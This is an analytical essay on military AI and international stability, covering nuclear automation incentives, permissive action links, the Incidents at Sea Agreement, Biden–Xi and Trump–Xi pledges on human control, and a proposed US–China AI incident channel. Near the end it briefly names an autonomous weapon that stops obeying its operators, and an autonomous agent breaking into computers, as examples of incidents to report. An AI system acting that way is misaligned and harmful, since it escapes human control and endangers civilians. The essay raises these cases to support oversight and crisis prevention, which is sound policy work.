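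His main argument concerns second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If A is confident that enough of its submarines and missiles would survive, it can wait and check a warning before responding. Software that responds faster but less reliably is then of little benefit to A and might start a war by mistake. So the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less risk it should take with AI in its nuclear forces. France, Britain, China and the United States have all said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. These statements fit the argument, but they are easy for governments to make, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they are true.

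By the same reasoning, a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike has more reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that automation might tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. He thinks it may also tempt Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior to America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. In 2018 President Putin spoke of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, but experts disagree about whether it exists or how close it is to deployment. Autocrats have a further motive to automate, because they often distrust their own soldiers and a machine will not refuse an order for political reasons.

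A rival's actions can also reduce confidence. If A uses drones and AI to track B's mobile missile launchers, B may fear that it could no longer retaliate and decide to launch at the first warning. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would work well enough for a successful first strike, since the launchers would move while A was preparing to hit them. The political scientist James Fearon similarly expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on AI with broadly human-level abilities. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. B might therefore automate its launch orders in response to A's tracking system even if the system doesn't work.

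Horowitz's argument about retaliation does not extend to most of the weapons in this debate. An air defence battery at the border has no reserve that is certain to survive, and a country that loses the first days of a conventional war may not get another chance. His more general point, that militaries want weapons to work, still applies, but in war commanders may accept less reliability and less control if the alternative is to leave their troops undefended. War changed what Patriot crews would accept in 1991, when they switched to automatic mode.

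Horowitz admits there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question even for nuclear forces. He expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is good enough to arouse enthusiasm but still has serious faults, which describes many current AI systems.

### What the evidence shows about skipped tests

The V-22, whose managers cut tests to meet a funding deadline, and the F-35 are examples of pressure from budgets and bureaucracy. Rivalry could still have an effect, because Congress often justifies the budgets by pointing to rivals. A programme manager may feel only the pressure of the deadline, even if the programme exists because of fear of the Soviet Union or China.

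Replicator comes closer to a test of the theory. The Pentagon announced it in 2023, aiming to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces. Here rivalry did set the deadline. The programme then struggled to meet its targets and had a string of test failures, according to DroneXL (2026). The Pentagon therefore did test the systems, and the tests found faults. In late 2025 Pentagon leaders moved the programme to Special Operations Command, where it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

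Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked for 54.6 billion dollars for the group, more than 240 times the 225.9 million it had that year. Most of that money depended on reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers 3 billion in additional discretionary money, which is still more than 13 times the group's 2026 budget. An office that grows so fast may have trouble hiring enough testers, which is a reason to watch the programme, although the growth is not evidence that it has skipped any tests.

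Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum is the clearest recent case of a government openly accepting more risk to move faster. But nobody has published a list of AI tests that his orders cancelled.

War with a rival can also slow the purchase of AI. Lackey says that American commands buy most of their AI software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained these accounts by the summer of 2026. The Navy was already cutting exercises and flying hours. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, so he has an interest in presenting this as a problem. If commands bought the software anyway, they might have to cut the training that helps crews notice its mistakes.

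The evidence that competition leads to carelessness is stronger for companies than for armies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues that fierce rivalry is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety. Scharre suggests that the rush to beat competitors may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliners' autopilots. But a company can lose customers within weeks of a rival's launch, while an army may wait decades to find out whether it was behind. Kreps disagrees with Brundage about speed. She thinks a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is more dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. But she is writing about the race to human-level AI, and armies rarely compete in the open.

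Scharre's warning in Foreign Affairs about the perception of a race is plausible, but no published study appears to have measured whether talk of an "arms race" changes how long anyone tests a weapon. Officials who use the phrase may already have decided to hurry, or may want a larger budget. The talk did not lead to much spending on AI at first, if Scharre was right that AI still made up only about 1 per cent of US defence spending in 2025.

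Researchers could test the effect directly by giving two groups of officers the same report on an unfinished air-defence system, telling one group that a rival is about to field its own, and asking both how many more months of testing they would order. The experiment would not reproduce the pressure of a real budget or a real war, but it would show whether news of a rival is enough to make officers order less testing.

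## What a state can do about a rival's failures

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and expected the United States to strike back. Its investigators later blamed a misaligned radar and mistakes by the crew, not AI. A few hours before the shootdown, the US Federal Aviation Administration had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace. The United States could keep its own airliners out of range without Iran's cooperation, even though it could not make the Iranian crew more careful.

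State A can protect itself from state B's failures in similar ways, and also give itself more time to find out what has happened. It usually needs B's cooperation to make the failures rarer.

### Protection that needs no agreement

Closing airspace limits the harm from a stray or misdirected weapon without slowing A's forces, but it costs airlines money, so governments have a reason to delay. Iran left its own airspace open that night. A can decide in advance who may close the border routes and on what evidence. If A followed Danzig's advice to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, it would also hold exercises in which officers see wreckage and must judge whether anyone caused it deliberately.

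If B's missile lands in A, or A's radar indicates an attack, A can check what happened before it responds. Suppose, with invented figures, that A's warning system raises one false alarm a year and never misses a real attack. A checks each alarm with other sensors, each of which confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real.

| Yearly chance of a real attack | Alarm alone | One check agrees | Two checks agree |
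|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (calm) | 0.1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 (crisis) | 9% | 90% | 99.9% |

In calm times, an alarm that one other sensor has confirmed is still about ten times more likely to be false than real. In a crisis, the same confirmation makes an attack likely, so leaders need fewer checks. These figures assume the sensors make independent errors, and a check that shares the warning system's faults adds much less. Confirmation keeps A from acting on a false warning or mistaking B's accident for an attack. But it takes minutes, and two checks would fail to confirm about one real attack in ten.

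Whether A can spare those minutes depends on what it would lose by waiting. It would lose less if some of its forces could survive a first strike. Such forces, typically missile submarines, also give a nuclear power less reason to take risks with AI. At the border, A could spread out its radars and hold some batteries in reserve. This need not delay new systems, but the reserve batteries would protect nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. B might also mistake a sudden dispersal for preparation for war, so A should make dispersal a peacetime routine.

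Limits on automatic responses can stop A's and B's systems from provoking each other. American stock exchanges have similar limits. They stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, stop it again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. They stopped trading in this way four times in March 2020.

A can put a similar limit on its own batteries. It could let the software fire two interceptors without approval and then require a crew to approve each further shot. If the software mistook airliners for missiles, it could fire only twice before a person had to decide. But in a real raid by twelve missiles, the last ten shots would need approval. If each approval took ten seconds, the final shot would come 100 seconds late. A could let one approval cover a whole raid, but then one mistaken approval could release all ten remaining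 shots.

Exchanges publish their limits, but A would want to hide its own. An enemy that knew the limit allowed two shots could use them up by sending two cheap drones first. However, a secret limit does not reassure B, whose commanders are deciding how fast their own weapons need to react.

A state can also have outsiders inspect its most dangerous systems. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, has spent five years urging nuclear-armed states to commission independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of their weapons and related systems. If reviewers found a fault in A's missile-warning software, repairing it would protect B from a mistaken attack. The review would take experts months, but the system could stay in service during that time.

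Finally, A can publish safety methods, such as a way to test whether air-defence software confuses airliners with missiles in snow. B's engineers could use the methods without admitting to a problem. Unlike A's other precautions, this could make B's software fail less often, which would reduce both stray shots and false warnings. Publishing them adds little delay to A's own programme, apart from the time officials need to check for secrets. If B lacks the engineers to apply the methods, publishing them will not help, and A has to decide whether to help B directly.

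### Permissive action links

The best-known safety device that one nuclear power has described to another is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. American engineers developed it around 1960, when the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe under light American guard. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces there. Early versions took a four-digit code. Later ones take longer codes, disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and are built so deeply into it that a thief would struggle to bypass them.

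The lock protects against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally who tries to use the weapon without permission. It does not stop a bomb from exploding in a fire, which engineers designed other devices to prevent. It also does not stop a president who has the code from acting on a false warning.

Codes have to reach the crew, so a lock can delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed his account. If Blair was right, even the state that invented the lock did not always use it properly, and A would have less control over B's use of a lock than over its own.

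### When the United States helped its rivals

An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war, so a state with good locks on its nuclear weapons would seem to gain by sharing the locks. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union, but it later withheld more advanced safety technology from China and Pakistan. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why it helped in the first case but not in the others.

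Scholars had mostly explained such decisions by the political damage from helping a rival and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters. If a device is simple, a description may be enough for the other side's engineers to build their own. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. They pass it on by working together, judging as they go what they can explain without revealing how their own weapons work. Ding argues that this requires trust built through sustained technical cooperation.

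He tests the argument on four cases, using archives and interviews.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Cooperation between scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks during some of the worst years of the Cold War. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American safeguards in a public speech. Soviet engineers could understand the idea of a coded switch without seeing an American bomb. Soviet weapons later had comparable locks, though it is hard to tell how much their designers learned from the Americans.

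By the 1990s the locks were much more closely tied to the design of the warhead. Chinese scientists were interested, but American officials feared that advising them would reveal too much about American weapons. Laboratories in the two countries worked together on less sensitive subjects until accusations of Chinese spying ended the exchange. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but did not give it PALs. Pakistani officials worried that a foreign lock might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon.

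Russia received more help. The heads of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in early 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanging information about warhead safety and security. Scientists from the two countries then worked together for years.

The Soviet case is Ding's best evidence that hostility alone does not explain the outcomes, because relations with Moscow in 1962 were worse than relations with Beijing for most of the 1990s. The contrast between Russia and China is harder to interpret because Russia's laboratories were short of money and wanted American support, and Russia already had warheads as advanced as America's, so an American engineer had less to give away. Trust between scientists looks important for complex help, but it may not be enough, and there are only four cases, all with the same donor.

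If Ding is right, governments have to build that trust before they need it. American and Chinese nuclear experts now have fewer chances to build it than they once did. The two countries opened a centre for nuclear security training outside Beijing in 2016, but competition between them has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026). NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial meeting at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings keep some experts in contact, but the participants cannot promise that their governments will share anything.

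### Which AI safety methods resemble a lock

The early PAL was easy to share because Americans could describe it without describing the bomb, and because it did not make the bomb more powerful. Some AI safety methods are hard to describe without describing the AI system itself, and some make the system more capable.

| Method | What A would have to share | Whether it would improve B's weapon |
|---|---|---|
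| Limits on where and how long a system may operate | A general description | Hardly |
| A code or second person to approve firing | A general description | No, and it may slow it |
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Descriptions of A's own failures | Slightly |
| Methods for designing tests | Written methods, perhaps sample data | Yes, if B fixes the faults it finds |
| Training that makes target recognition more reliable | Code, data and practical experience | Yes, directly |

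Limits and approval codes are the closest to a PAL. They restrict the software from outside, so B could add them to its air defences without showing A any source code, and A would not have to reveal how well its own system recognises aircraft. But like a PAL, they don't change how the software classifies what it detects. If B's software classifies an airliner as a missile and the crew accepts the classification, the officer with the approval code will enter it.

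A has the most reason to withhold from B the methods that would correct this mistake, because better target recognition would protect airliners over the border but also help B shoot down A's aircraft in a war. Similarly, researchers developed training from human feedback partly as a safety method for language models, and it also made the models much more useful.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the comparison with PALs and accepts that the United States may again wish to make competitors safer for its own benefit. It suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters. This would protect American secrets but leave out most of the complex help that Ding found valuable. A compromise would be to share methods of testing for failures that both endanger civilians and make the weapon less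 effective in war, such as software that freezes after running too long. A would still be helping B's weapon work, so it would have to care more about protecting its own airliners than about benefiting from B's breakdowns.

Mathematical verification is another candidate. For certain kinds of AI problem, engineers can now prove that a system will never fail under specified conditions. Mathematicians can publish the method, and B can apply it in secret. But the proof covers only the specified conditions, and A would have to take B's word for the result. According to a paper on nuclear command from CSIS (2025), an American think tank (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025), missing technical details and poor terminology often obstruct discussion of these methods. American and Chinese officers might need to agree on what "reliable" means before they could usefully compare proofs.

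A state may also use a weapon more boldly once it is safer, as risk compensation predicts. Suppose a lock cut each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by 80 per cent, and B then kept four times as many weapons ready to fire. The total risk would fall by only 20 per cent, and if B kept more than five times as many ready, it would rise. Similarly, the American locks made it more acceptable to leave weapons at allied bases. A should therefore ask whether B is cautious now because it fears losing control, since a lock would remove that fear.

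### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

A and B can also agree on how their forces behave when they meet. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range, practised attacks on each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep clear of one another and banned mock attacks that involved aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each side had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that would endanger shipping. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers met every year to discuss them.

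The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or the speed of its weapons. Serious incidents became less common, and the annual meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. The rules could prevent misunderstandings, but they did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over the right to sail there.

Uncrewed vessels fit these rules badly. In December 2016 a Chinese navy boat picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the American crew asked for it back by radio. China said it had wanted to protect shipping, and returned the drone five days later. In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would extend the idea of the 1972 rules to encounters with autonomous systems.

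Such an agreement might require a drone to identify itself as uncrewed, hold its course when a crewed ship comes near, and transmit the contact details of someone who can recall it. These rules would reduce the risk of A's and B's drones triggering hostile responses from each other, or of a crew mistaking a malfunction for an attack. They would also make a drone easier to find and predict, so neither navy would want to follow them during a secret mission.

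Compliance with rules about a drone's behaviour would be easier to check than a promise about its software. In 1972 a captain could see whether another ship was aiming its guns, and a captain today can see whether a drone holds its course, but not whether its software passed its tests. This is a reason to write the rules about behaviour, even if engineers care more about the code. A single violation would not show whether the owner had broken the rules or the software had failed, so the navies would still need annual meetings to review violations.

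### Promises to keep humans in control

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the promise in their published accounts of the meeting. It was an unusually clear statement on a subject China had been reluctant to discuss.

The promise covered only the final decision. A president could keep that decision and still rely on AI to detect missiles, assess the damage and recommend a response. The promise therefore does little about false warnings, although it rules out a machine that would act on one by itself. It hardly slows either country down, because neither has said it wants such a machine. Neither leader offered a way to check the other's compliance, and an inspector would need access to some of the most secret systems either country has.

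Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision made by "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for AI. He also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

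These are different promises. A strict version of the promise about "any" decision might forbid Patriot's automatic mode, while a ban on starting major operations without a human would probably allow it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

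VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so they are unlikely to have settled the details themselves.

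Bessent told his interviewer that competition in AI would not affect the understanding. That is hard to accept where combat speed is concerned, because commanders who fear a faster rival may want to remove human checks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Human approval is a weak safeguard if a crew approves every recommendation in two seconds.

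Liao also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could write some together without revealing any software. For instance, they could describe an air-defense battery that has misidentified an airliner, and agree on what a human would have to see and do before the battery fired.

### Declarations by larger groups

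The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. States that endorse it commit to test military AI throughout its life, train people to recognise automation bias, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The November version dropped the February text's call for human control over nuclear decisions.

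The declaration is not legally binding, and it has no inspectors. If a state keeps its commitments, its neighbours face less danger from stray weapons and bad advice, and its own forces wait somewhat longer for new systems. If it doesn't, outsiders might not find out. The declaration is probably most useful to governments that want to test properly but have not worked out how, because their officials can learn from other members. It is unclear from the public record how active that cooperation has been since the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

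The Hague summit also began a separate series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to Spain's Foreign Ministry, the Hague summit adopted a call to action in 2023, and a second summit, in Seoul, adopted a "Blueprint for Action" in 2024. The United States supported both documents, but China signed only the call to action.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed its outcome document, "Pathways to Action", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The 20 principles they accepted cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, "robust testing" and training. States would also share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government could cite national security and share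 nothing.

More states joined later, and by July the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45, still fewer than the more than 60 that endorsed the Seoul document. France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list. India did not sign, so the declaration gives Pakistan no new promise from the country whose missile landed on its territory in 2022.

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that the document omits three of the five core recommendations from the summits' own expert commission, and that it is unclear whether there will be another summit. Fewer states may have signed partly because the 2026 text was supposed to move from principles to practice, which raised harder questions. But a state worried about American, Chinese or Russian accidents gained no new commitment from any of those governments.

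### The US–China incident channel

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that he kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal. This probably made it easier to accept. Five days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

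The announcement gave no date for the channel to open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

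Triolo thinks an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both examples could involve civilian systems. The useful information about a military accident would come from a missile unit or a cyber command, and company reports would not include it. A channel for military accidents would therefore need duty officers with access to those units.

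The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 could serve as a model. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. An AI agreement could name the events that require notification just as plainly, for instance an autonomous weapon that has crossed a border or stopped obeying its operators.

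Even a well-designed channel works only if somebody answers. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may stay silent because it does not yet know what to say, or because it wants to show its anger. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long sent test messages every hour. Regular tests help with equipment and staffing, but they cannot ensure that a minister will take a call.

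A message can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the Russians recognised the mistake. If A reports through the new channel that one of its drones is out of control, B's air-defence crews need to hear about it within minutes.

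How much a channel would slow A down depends on how A uses it. A can send a warning while its forces carry on. If it waits for B's explanation before responding, it loses time, and B could exploit the delay by attacking and calling the attack an accident. A could limit that danger by moving its own people and aircraft out of the way while it waits, and by setting a deadline for evidence. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

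The American plans had grown somewhat by 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange could give AI experts some of the experience of working together that Ding considers necessary for complex help. But neither government has offered to discuss how it tests weapons.

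Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The Shenzhen meeting added Bessent's account of human control, but neither side announced a date for opening the channel. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Without settling any of their larger disputes, they could make the channel more useful there by agreeing on a short list of triggers, naming the offices that will answer, and setting a date for the first test message.
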